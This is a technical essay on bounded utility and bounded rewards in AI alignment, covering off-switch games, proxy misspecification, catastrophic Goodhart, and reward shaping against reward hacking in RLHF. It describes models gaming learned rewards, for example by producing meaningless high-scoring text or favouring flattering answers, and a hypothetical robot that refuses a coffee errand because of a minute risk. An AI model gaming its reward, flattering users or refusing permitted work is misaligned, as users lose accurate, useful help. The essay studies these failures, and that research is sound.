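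A lexicographic ranking does not require safety violations to have a minimum size, but it lets even the smallest difference in risk determine the robot's choice. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else and is told to fetch coffee by car. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot may refuse. They consider shutdown an easier case because the command is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot ready when the autopilot is switched off. They also assume that the human makes mistakes only about the task, never about the shutdown command. They leave open how to build a robot with such preferences.

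Treating small differences in risk as ties would make the robot more useful, but it can also make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose the robot ignores differences of up to one in a million, and options A, B and C have risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 in a million. If C is best for the task and A is worst, the robot prefers C to B and B to A, but it also prefers A to C because the difference in risk between them is too large to ignore.

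With a bounded task reward, the designer can decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a robot's drive to get coffee has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone, and the coffee is worth 1% of the range of the task reward. If the penalty for a death is 10,000 times that range, the expected penalty is 0.1% of the range and the robot goes. If the penalty is a million times the range, the expected penalty is 10% and the robot stays home.

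## Bounding a learned reward during training

A limit on the task reward keeps it from outweighing safety, but the reward can still measure the wrong thing. Developers of language models usually train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what people want. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model fitted to human choices. Clipping or squashing that score bounds only the proxy, whereas the earlier proofs bound the human's utility itself. A proxy that runs from 0 to 1 can still give its highest score to a response that harms her, however severe the harm.

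### Leaving out part of what people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved an early result about how much harm an incomplete proxy can do. In their model, the human values several attributes of the world. For a recommendation system, these might be revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Her utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ. The robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

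In their example, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, so utility is 17.6. A robot that maximises revenue plus engagement quality, and lowers the other two equally to do so, raises utility at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the robot keeps going, and if no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement quality at 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a utility of 14.1.

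Their main theorem covers cases where the loss can be far larger. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. This means that the set is closed and that no attribute can run off to infinity, up or down, within it.
- For every u, every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, and every omitted attribute k, the robot eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that bₖ is low enough.

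To prove that the first condition implies the second, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take the state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that this state exists. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy value above that of every state with utility of at least u.

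The first condition rules out a lower bound on utility. If U never fell below m, every state with C(s) ≤ 0 would have utility of at least m. The set of these states is not compact, because it is defined without the lowest values bᵢ, so attributes can fall without limit.

An upper bound on utility does not limit the loss from optimizing a proxy. Suppose two attributes, a and b, satisfy a + b ≤ 0, and utility is U = 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b), which is always below 2. The best state is a = b = 0, where U is 0. A robot whose proxy is a will lower b as far as it can in order to raise a. If b can fall to −5, utility ends at about −146, and if b can fall to −10, it ends at about −22,000.

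Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise the theorem as showing that the human can end up arbitrarily worse off. In any one world, though, each attribute has a fixed lowest value, so utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its lowest. The theorem guarantees that for any level of utility, however low, there are worlds where bₖ is low enough for the robot to bring utility down to that level.

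Much of the conclusion would still hold if the human's utility had a lower bound. If her utility were e^U instead of U, for example, it would never fall below 0, and she would rank the states in the same order. The proof for a given u needs compactness only at that level, and for e^U the sets are compact at every level above 0. So the robot could still bring her arbitrarily close to the worst possible utility.

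The paper proposes two remedies, neither of which involves a bound. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, any increase in a suitable proxy also increases utility. Alternatively, the human can replace the proxy as circumstances change, which works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

### A penalty for drifting from the original model

In RLHF, the usual protection against a flawed reward model is the drift penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the original. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives response x the probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it P(x), the divergence is

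KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times this divergence. Raising one response's probability from 10% to 20% and lowering all the others in proportion gives a divergence of 0.044.

Keeping the language model close to where it started is meant to keep the reward model's errors small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this can fail completely. In the paper, the proxy reward is the true utility V plus an error X. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the original model, then for any target, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model.

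The policy does this by occasionally producing a very high score. It raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average. Suppose the original chance of a score above t was 1/t³, and c is 10. For t = 1,000,000, the chance rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and the divergence is 0.0003. For t = 1,000,000,000, the divergence is less than a millionth. If the original chance were e^(−t), a tail just too thin to count as heavy, the divergence would stay close to 10 however large t was.

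Nearly all responses stay the same, so if the true utility has a light tail, its average hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The outcome is better when utility and error are independent and both have light tails. As β shrinks, average utility then grows without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. For example, suppose both follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for utility and 2 for the error. The best policy raises average utility by 1/β and average error by 4/β, so four-fifths of the apparent improvement is spurious. If utility is bounded and the error still follows a bell curve, average utility approaches its maximum as β shrinks.

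Independence is a strong assumption. In a counterexample from the paper, utility follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The reward model scores every response correctly except those with utility between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The very highest scores then belong almost entirely to mediocre responses with large errors. Someone who accepts only responses above an ever higher score ends up with an average utility of about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the misjudged responses the better ones are more likely to pass.)

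### What a bound adds to the penalty

A bounded score cannot have a heavy tail, because its chance of exceeding the bound is zero. Kwa and colleagues therefore note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The total variation distance used earlier for the robot's beliefs gives the size of the effect. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(KL/2), so if the proxy has a range of B, its average can rise by at most

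B√(KL/2).

With a range of 100 and a divergence of 0.0002, the gain is at most 1. The same inequality applies to the human's utility, so if its range is also 100, a change this small in the model can lower her average utility by at most 1. Bounding only the proxy would not guarantee any limit on that loss.

The bound has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who instead bounds the average reward. A policy can then bring the bounded average close to its maximum through rare responses with enormous scores, while diverging very little from the original model. As a result, every near-optimal policy gives the human about as much utility as the original model.

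Strictly speaking, the problem cannot arise in a language model with a limited context, because there are only finitely many possible texts and therefore finitely many scores. It can still matter in practice if the tail looks heavy over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random sequences looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The larger model's scores for random sequences were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

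Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out a heavy tail. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and others found that true quality eventually falls as training continues to optimize a proxy. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the proxy's errors depend on the true utility, which can occur even when the tail is light.

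Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created heavy tails while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. At the 8th power, for example, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 1 stays at 1. With the usual KL penalty, this change was enough to make quality, as measured by a stronger reward model, rise and then collapse while the proxy reward generally kept rising.

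The collapse did not occur when they replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily than KL does. For order 2, this divergence is log Σ P(x)²/Q(x), which is about 18 in the example with t = 1,000,000, compared with 0.0003 for KL. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to find text that exploits a reward model's weaknesses.

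So the reward does not have to be bounded if the penalty is strict enough. If the Rényi divergence of order 2 is D and the reward has a standard deviation of s under the original model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average reward to s√(e^D − 1). As with the robot's beliefs, finite variance can partly replace a bound. Guarantees for the ordinary KL penalty still depend on light tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learners whose reward model is wrong, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

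### Six ways to use the same reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared ways of transforming a learned reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO updates the language model using a second network, the critic, which predicts the return.

After the model was trained for one pass through about 33,000 examples, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared its answers with the starting model's. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won, adjusted for answer length. The starting model's rate is 50% by definition. Here r is the original score, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

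| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| r, unshaped | none | 0.1% |
| r minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation | none | 0.03% |
| r clipped to within one running standard deviation of its running mean | both sides, but they move | 0.0% |
| log of sigmoid(r − a high score for the starting model) | above only | 47.6% |
| r rescaled so that its running minimum is 0 and its running maximum is 1 (min–max) | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
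| sigmoid(r − the starting model's score) | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

With the unshaped reward, the score kept rising as the answers got worse. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace produced a string of technical and space-related words with almost no meaning.

The most successful method, called Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of the starting model's answer from the score of the new answer to the same prompt, then applies the sigmoid to the difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer. An answer that scores 5 points higher than the starting model's gets a reward of 0.993, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995. The second 5 points add less than 0.007 to the reward, so the language model has little to gain from them.

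Fu and colleagues found that these probabilities matched the judge's verdicts reasonably well up to about 0.8 and less well above that. The sigmoid leaves only about 0.2 of reward to gain in this unreliable region, though it does not correct the scores there.

The log-sigmoid method never gives a reward above 0, but its penalties have no limit. It avoided the collapse but still finished slightly below the starting model. The missing lower bound may have caused this, but the method also measures scores from a different point, the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

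### Why clipping failed

The clipped run did as badly as the unshaped one, even though clipping limits the reward on both sides. One possible explanation, which Fu and colleagues do not offer, is that the limits in the formula depend on the running mean and so rise as the scores rise. This means the reward is bounded at any moment but not over the whole of training. Suppose the mean climbs from 0 to 10 during training while the standard deviation stays at 1. The limits move from −1 and 1 to 9 and 11. An answer that scores one point above the recent average always earns more than an average answer, even if the average has already drifted far from anything people like.

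The other results fit this account. Dividing by the running standard deviation also measures each answer against a moving average, and it failed too. Min–max rescaling also has moving limits, but each new record score stretches the scale, so each further point of score adds less to the reward. A fixed ceiling of 5 on the reward reduced reward hacking, where the proxy rises while real quality falls. A direct test of this account would compare clipping at fixed upper and lower limits with clipping at moving ones.

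Fixed limits on the reward do not always prevent reward hacking. Fu and colleagues also tried sigmoid(3(r − 3)), which stays between 0 and 1 but is almost flat near r = 0 and then rises steeply. The model learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward. They conclude from such comparisons that a shaped reward should rise quickly at the start of training and then level off gradually.

Some runs avoided the collapse without limiting the reward. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%. Two other attempts to improve the reward model ended at 0%, including one that tried to separate quality from length.

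### What the critic learns from

Fu and colleagues' explanation of why bounded rewards help is that they make the critic's job easier. The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns, so very large returns can destabilise it. Their theorem assumes that the reward for each token, or piece of text, stays between −1 and 1. As before, this keeps the return within 1/(1 − γ) of zero, so its variance is at most

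1/(1 − γ)².

With the paper's γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, too loose to explain much. But the shaped reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives only with the last token of an answer, so its variance is at most 1/4, apart from the small KL penalties along the way. An unshaped reward has no such limit. In the experiments, the critic's errors were more stable with PAR.

Limiting drift from the original model explains less. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If r lies between 0 and B, this policy's KL divergence from the original model cannot exceed B/β. Fu and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 0.005, so the limit for PAR is 200, and a model could turn its answers into nonsense at a much smaller divergence.

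The results on other models support the idea that the critic matters. With PPO on a second dataset, the unshaped reward led to a win rate of zero for Gemma2-9B and a sharp collapse for Llama3.1-8B, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with either reward. To check the automated judge on this dataset, two authors compared 200 pairs of answers themselves. One preferred the PAR-trained model 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

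PAR made less difference with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the rest of its group. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the unshaped reward, and to about 62% with PAR. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%.

GRPO's normalization may be another reason for the small effect, though Fu and colleagues do not discuss it. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two answers, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 10 or by 0.0001 (ignoring a small constant added for numerical stability). So when the sigmoid flattens out and shrinks the differences between rewards, GRPO enlarges them again. With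 groups of five answers, as in the paper, the sigmoid still affects the relative spacing of the rewards but does not shrink the overall signal.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to raise the win rate of the best model found during training. Its main benefit is keeping quality high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. In runs twice as long, PAR's win rate stayed high, while the win rates for min–max rescaling and averaged reward models declined.

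### Capping the reward while a model writes

Reward models can also guide a language model without further training, by changing which token it picks next. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested caps in this setting. As the uncapped reward was given more weight, the scores rose, but GPT-4 eventually rated the guided answers as good as or better than the unguided ones less than 40% of the time. With a fixed cap of 2 on the reward for each token, this did not happen at any weight they tried. The result supports the view that Fu and colleagues' clipping failed because its limits moved, not because clipping never works.

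A cap also removes useful distinctions. If the cap is 2, answers that deserve 3 and 6 both get 2. In one comparison, guidance with an uncapped reward raised the average score from 2.95 to 3.10, while a capped reward raised it only to 2.96. With another method of guidance, the capped version did slightly better than the uncapped one, 3.29 against 3.26. Min–max rescaling keeps high scores distinct, but a single outlier shrinks the differences among ordinary answers. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 100, for example, become 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1.

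Wang and colleagues also ask which bounded reward would serve the user best. Suppose a model initially gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user's utilities for them are 1 and 2. Training on the user's utility with β = 1 raises the probability of the neutral answer to only 23%, because the penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 69%, and the user's average utility is 1.69 rather than 1.23.

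They prove that the best reward bounded between 0 and B is a step function, which gives B to answers above a certain utility and 0 to answers below it. The threshold equals the resulting policy's average utility, which is 1.69 here. So even a perfectly known utility function is not the best bounded reward to train on when there is a KL penalty.

To use the step, the developer must be able to tell which side of the threshold an answer falls on. If the reward model wrongly places an answer just above the threshold, then with B = 3 and β = 1 that answer becomes e³, or about 20, times more likely relative to those below. Wang and colleagues use a smoother curve, partly because a hard step is so sensitive to small differences. In their tests, GPT-4 rated answers from the model trained with the smoother curve as good as or better than those from the uncapped reward about 67% of the time. That figure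 includes ties, so it is weaker evidence of improvement than a 67% win rate would be.

### A bounded reward can still be wrong

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a weighted average of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose an honest answer has a 60% chance of being acceptable to the user, and a flattering one has a 30% chance. The spurious feature is 0 for the honest answer and 1 for the flattering one. If the reward gives 70% of its weight to acceptability and 30% to the spurious feature, the flattering answer scores higher (0.51) than the honest one (0.42), even though the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

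A model that starts by giving each answer half the time has an acceptance rate of 45%. Training it with a KL penalty weight of 0.05 makes the flattering answer 86% likely and lowers the acceptance rate to 34%. A stronger penalty or a narrower reward range would make the drop smaller, but training on this reward still wouldn't help. The paper gives its own two-answer example in which training lowers true acceptance even though the reward looked predictive before training.

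The same limitation appears in the earlier guarantee that the human loses at most 2δ of utility if the AI's values are within δ of hers. If we know only that the proxy and the true utility both lie between 0 and 1, we can conclude only that δ ≤ 1, so the guarantee allows her to lose the whole range. The robot in an assistance game can reduce its error by watching the human, but a reward model that stays fixed during training cannot, however tightly the developer bounds its output.

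Shaping can also add errors. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. Reducing δ itself requires better data or a better reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this by building the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, so that features such as length and style have less influence on it. The paper reports less over-optimisation than with standard reward models. Developers could still bound the output of such a model to limit how far training can exploit the remaining errors.

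## Whether human preferences are bounded, and what imposing a bound changes

Squashing a reward model's score into a bounded range changes only a proxy, but squashing the human's own utility changes what the robot takes her to want. This does no harm if her preferences are already bounded and the designer finds the right limits. If her preferences are unbounded, the robot will make some choices that she would not make for herself.

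### A lottery that is better than itself

Unbounded preferences cause problems even for someone who never calculates an expected utility. A short proof by Paul Christiano from 2022 starts with an endless list of prizes, each more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that a person would give up any prize for a coin toss between the next one and nothing. Bounded utility rules out such a list, because no prize can be twice as good as one that is already more than halfway to the upper bound.

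Now take a lottery that gives nothing with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8 and so on. Replace each result with a coin toss for the next prize, so that a player who would have won nothing tosses for the first prize, a player who would have won the first prize tosses for the second, and so on. The person prefers each toss to the result it replaces, so they prefer the new lottery to the old one. But half of the tosses lose, so the chance of nothing is still 1/2. The chance of the first prize is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of the second is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The two lotteries are the same, so the person prefers the lottery to itself.

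The proof makes two assumptions besides the list of prizes. Dominance means that improving every branch of a lottery improves the lottery, even if there are infinitely many branches. Antisymmetry means that nobody prefers A to B and also B to A. Christiano does not assume that the person has a utility function, that she can compare every pair of gambles, or that her preferences have no cycles.

If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. Under this principle, a mixture of gambles that are each better than nothing is better than nothing, and a mixture of gambles that are each worse than nothing is worse than nothing. Suppose a lottery pays 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair 1 with −3, 9 with −27 and so on, each pair is worse than nothing, so the lottery is too. If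 we instead leave the 1 on its own and pair −3 with 9, −27 with 81 and so on, the 1 and each pair are better than nothing, so the lottery is also better than nothing.

Christiano considers giving up unbounded utility the easiest way out, but admits that we may not be able to simply reject our preferences. Garrabrant replies that, as with the St. Petersburg game, we can restrict which lotteries a person must have preferences about. Christiano answers that our real beliefs about, say, the number of happy people who will ever live already seem to have a distribution like that of the St. Petersburg prizes. Allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes does not obviously help either. If a child may later face any of infinitely many decisions, parents deciding how to raise that child already face a lottery over all of them.

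### Bets that together always lose

Vann McGee's argument for bounded utility uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. As Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, present it, a stranger tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers an endless series of bets. The first four are as follows, with amounts in units of utility:

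| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if tails never comes | 3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | 9 if on toss 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | 21 if on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | 45 if on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

Each later bet follows the same pattern, and every one is worth taking on its own. But if the first tails comes on toss 1, the player gains 3 on the first bet and loses 4 on the second. If it comes on toss 2, she gains 9 and loses 10. Someone who takes all the bets always loses 1, even though the bets' expected values add up to 2.

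The stakes have to keep doubling, so a ceiling on utility stops the series. If no gain can exceed 50, the stranger has to stop after the fourth bet. The player then has a 7 in 8 chance of losing 1 and a 1 in 16 chance of gaining 45, for an average gain of about 1.9.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that it is a mistake to judge the bets one at a time. In their story of Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who can stay in the Garden of Eden only if she takes finitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece makes her better off, so she takes them all and God expels her. This can happen even if her utility is bounded, because the whole apple and the value of staying are both finite. Eve should instead choose among complete sets of pieces. No set is best, but many are better than taking every piece.

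They also show that the stranger could profit from people with bounded utility. He splits each bet into many small ones and offers each to a different person, who risks losing 1 to gain slightly more than 2. Each person makes a good bet if their utility is proportional to money over such small amounts, yet the stranger still gains 1 overall. This requires an infinitely large group, but nobody in it has to value enormous prizes.

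In *Trust in Bayes*, Yudkowsky adds that a bound does not prevent endless delay. Someone whose utility cannot exceed 1 could trade 0.5 today for 0.75 tomorrow, then 0.875 the day after, and never collect anything. Neel Krishnaswami objects in the discussion that discounting prevents this, because each day's delay then reduces the payoff's value, and the remaining gain soon becomes too small to make up for the loss. Krishnaswami also defends McGee's main point that choosing bet by bet is reliable only if the expected value of the whole series equals the sum of the separate expected values. The two are equal if the player's running total always stays within fixed limits.

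The Dutch book is the weaker of the two arguments for a bound. No robot will ever take infinitely many bets, and after any finite number of them the robot is ahead on average. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that a robot would also be safe if it could commit in advance to stopping. Christiano's proof is harder to reject because it involves only one lottery and one choice.

### Preferences that seem to have no limit

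Yudkowsky replies to McGee that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He argues that if a decision method fails for someone who loves life without limit, that person should replace the method and keep the love of life. Caring less about a long life to satisfy a theorem would be like deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 because one's theory recommends the smaller sum.

Yudkowsky's own example of an unbounded preference implies a bounded utility for finite lifespans, unless living forever has infinite utility, which no ordinary utility function allows. He would prefer an 80% chance of living forever plus a one in a million chance of living a googolplex years (a finite but unimaginably large number) to an 80.0001% chance of living N years, for every finite N. He concludes that the utility function behind this preference is unbounded. But if living forever has finite utility, the first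 gamble has a fixed expected utility that 0.800001 × u(N) never exceeds, so u(N), the utility of living N years, has an upper bound.

Arntzenius and colleagues give a better example. Their Methuselah says that for any chance p above zero, there is some number of years n such that he would rather have a chance p of living n more years than a dollar for certain. This preference doesn't look confused, but it means his utility has no upper limit, because the n years must have more than 1/p times the utility of a dollar, and 1/p grows without limit as p shrinks.

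Other people report that their preferences seem bounded. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a defence of bounded utility, says that when its author tries to imagine a perfect world, each change improves it by less than the one before, and the value seems to level off. Someone who only wanted paperclips could always add more and would never notice the value levelling off.

Whether a person's preferences are bounded may depend on what the person cares about. Beckstead and Thomas mention boredom as a possible reason extra years of life might eventually be worth almost nothing, though they doubt it. They find a limit on the value of saving lives much less plausible, since the millionth person saved gains as much as the first. So a robot that books hotels for Alice may be able to safely assume a bound that would be wrong if she asked it to run her charity.

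Observing a person's choices will not show whether her utility is bounded. She makes finitely many choices among finitely many options, and if an unbounded utility function explains those choices, so does a bounded one that matches it on those options and levels off beyond them.

### The price of a bound and the price of having none

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are must accept one of three unattractive properties:

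- A reckless theory holds that any sure gain, however good, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.
- A timid theory holds that for some prize and some chance of winning it, no larger prize would make up for a slightly smaller chance.
- A non-transitive theory holds that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

In the devil's deathbed offers, each swap trades a ticket for one with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. If a large enough prize always makes up for a slight loss of probability, every swap in some long series is an improvement. By transitivity, the last ticket is then better than the first, even though its chance of winning is tiny. Someone who maximises expected utility is reckless, meaning she accepts all these swaps, if her utility has no upper bound. If it has one, she is timid, meaning that at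 some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slight loss of probability.

Timidity is hardest to defend when the possible loss is tiny. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second plan saves 10,000 lives with probability 9.9% and 999 with probability 0.1%. A third saves 100,000 or 998, with the same probabilities. Each step multiplies the number saved in the 9.9% case by ten and lowers the number saved in the 0.1% case by one. After 1,000 steps, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may hold that this plan is no better than the first, in which case it has to deny that at least one of the steps is an improvement.

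A bound also makes people very reluctant to take risks for larger gains. Suppose a coin toss gives Alice 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years brings her utility close enough to its upper bound, she will refuse a second hour of misery on tails in exchange for raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years.

A bound on losses matters more for safety than a bound on gains. If the utility function has a lower bound on suffering, making a possible disaster far larger adds almost nothing to its weight once it is close to that bound. Someone with this utility function would accept a coin toss in which heads makes 10⁸⁰ people suffer instead of a much smaller crowd, as long as tails gives one person a second enjoyable day. A robot with this utility function still tries to avoid disasters, but it has little reason to keep a likely disaster small.

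Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that for any reckless theory, there is a version of the St. Petersburg game that is better, by the theory's standards, than every prize it can give, so the player would be disappointed with any result. They also show that a reckless person who thinks an infinite payoff is better than any finite one must prefer even the slightest chance of it to any finite gain. They are unsure how much this matters in practice, because someone choosing between cake and ice cream may think an infinite payoff is equally likely either way.

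Philosophers call this preference for tiny chances of enormous value fanaticism, and some defend it. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the alternatives are worse, partly because anyone who rejects fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Bounded utility leads to the inconsistent rankings. If t extra years have utility t/(t + 10), a 50% chance of 10 years is better than a certain year, with an expected utility of 0.25 against 0.09. When both prizes are a thousand times larger, the certain 1,000 years is better, at 0.99 against 0.50. Wilkinson finds this arbitrary, but a person might reply that she has much more to lose in the second case.

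### How well the ancient Egyptians lived

Wilkinson's best-known objection is that a bound makes present choices depend on distant facts. Suppose Alice wants as many happy lives as possible across all of history, and her utility for n billion of them is n/(n + 10). She can add 1 billion for certain or take a 15% chance of adding 10 billion. If there were no happy lives before, the certain option adds 0.091 to her expected utility and the gamble adds 0.075, so she takes the certain option. If there were already 30 billion, the certain option adds 0.0061 and the gamble adds 0.0075, so she gambles. Before deciding, she would have to find out how many ancient Egyptians were happy, although nothing she does can affect them. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2023) calls an argument of this kind perhaps the most compelling one for fanaticism.

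Some bounded functions avoid this dependence. With 1 − e^(−n/10), each earlier happy life shrinks the value of all later gains by the same factor, so the number of happy lives in Egypt doesn't affect whether the certain option ranks above the gamble. But this function has no lower bound if the total can be negative.

Even this function gives troubling results when a payoff depends on an uncertain past. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the records are fake, and the total so far is 100 if they are genuine and 0 if they are fake. One policy adds 8 if the records are genuine, and another adds 1 if they are fake. With 1 − e^(−n/10), the second policy raises expected utility nearly four times as much as the first, because the first helps only if utility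 is already close to its bound. *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* discusses a swindler who exploits this. He tells someone who remembers an immensely long and happy life that her memories are false, then offers her a much longer life for five dollars.

The same discussion considers removing Egypt from the calculation by using Colyvan's rule, which compares options by their differences. A commenter points out that the rule changes nothing when utility is bounded, because the average difference between two options then equals the difference between their averages. To remove Egypt altogether, the robot would have to apply the bound to the change that each choice makes.

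That makes the robot inconsistent. Suppose it values a change of x at x/(x + 10). It refuses to pay 2 for a 10% chance of 100, because it values the prize at 0.09 on average and the price at 0.17. But if someone splits this ticket into ten, each with a price of 0.2 and a 10% chance of 10, it values each prize at 0.05 on average and each price at 0.02. It therefore buys all ten, even if they all win or lose together, which makes them equivalent to the ticket it refused.

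The usual assistance game avoids much of the problem by discounting future rewards, which keeps the total return bounded if the reward at each step is bounded. Past rewards don't affect its choices, because they add the same constant to every option. The drawback is that rewards far in the future hardly count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its full value. Distant places can still matter if the reward at each step levels off as the total happiness in the world at that step rises.

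### A robot that leaves the question open

Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who is unsure which theory of value is right, and who averages over the theories, must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless one. This suggests a problem with letting an assistance-game robot decide for itself whether the human's utility is bounded, even though the robot is supposed to learn what she wants.

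The robot averages over θ in this way. Suppose it is 99% sure that Alice's utility for t extra years is t/(t + 10), and gives 1% to the hypothesis that it is t/1,000. The average is 0.99t/(t + 10) + 0.00001t, which has no upper limit. Getting 1,000 years for certain is worth 0.99, and a one in a trillion chance of 10¹⁸ years is worth about 10. The robot therefore takes the gamble, even though it is 99% sure that she would much prefer the certain 1,000 years. One unbounded hypothesis with any positive probability makes the average unbounded, unless another hypothesis cancels it, so the designer cannot leave the question of whether her utility is bounded to the robot.

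A bound that is too high has nearly the same effect as no bound. One commenter in *How do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* notes that a bound can be very large. If the welfare of all of ancient Egypt counts as 1, the bound might still be above 10¹⁰⁰. The Egyptology objection then matters little in practice, because the utility function is almost a straight line over everything that has ever happened. But the bound also gives little protection against gambles on tiny probabilities. The robot would give up a guaranteed gain of 1 for any chance above 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ if the prize were large enough.

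The proofs that expected utility exists work with any finite bound, but the guarantees about the robot's behaviour weaken as the bound grows. In the off-switch game, for example, the error rate that the robot is guaranteed to tolerate is inversely proportional to the bound, so it falls from 13% at a bound of 60 to less than one in a hundred million at a bound of a billion.

### What squashing does to a preference

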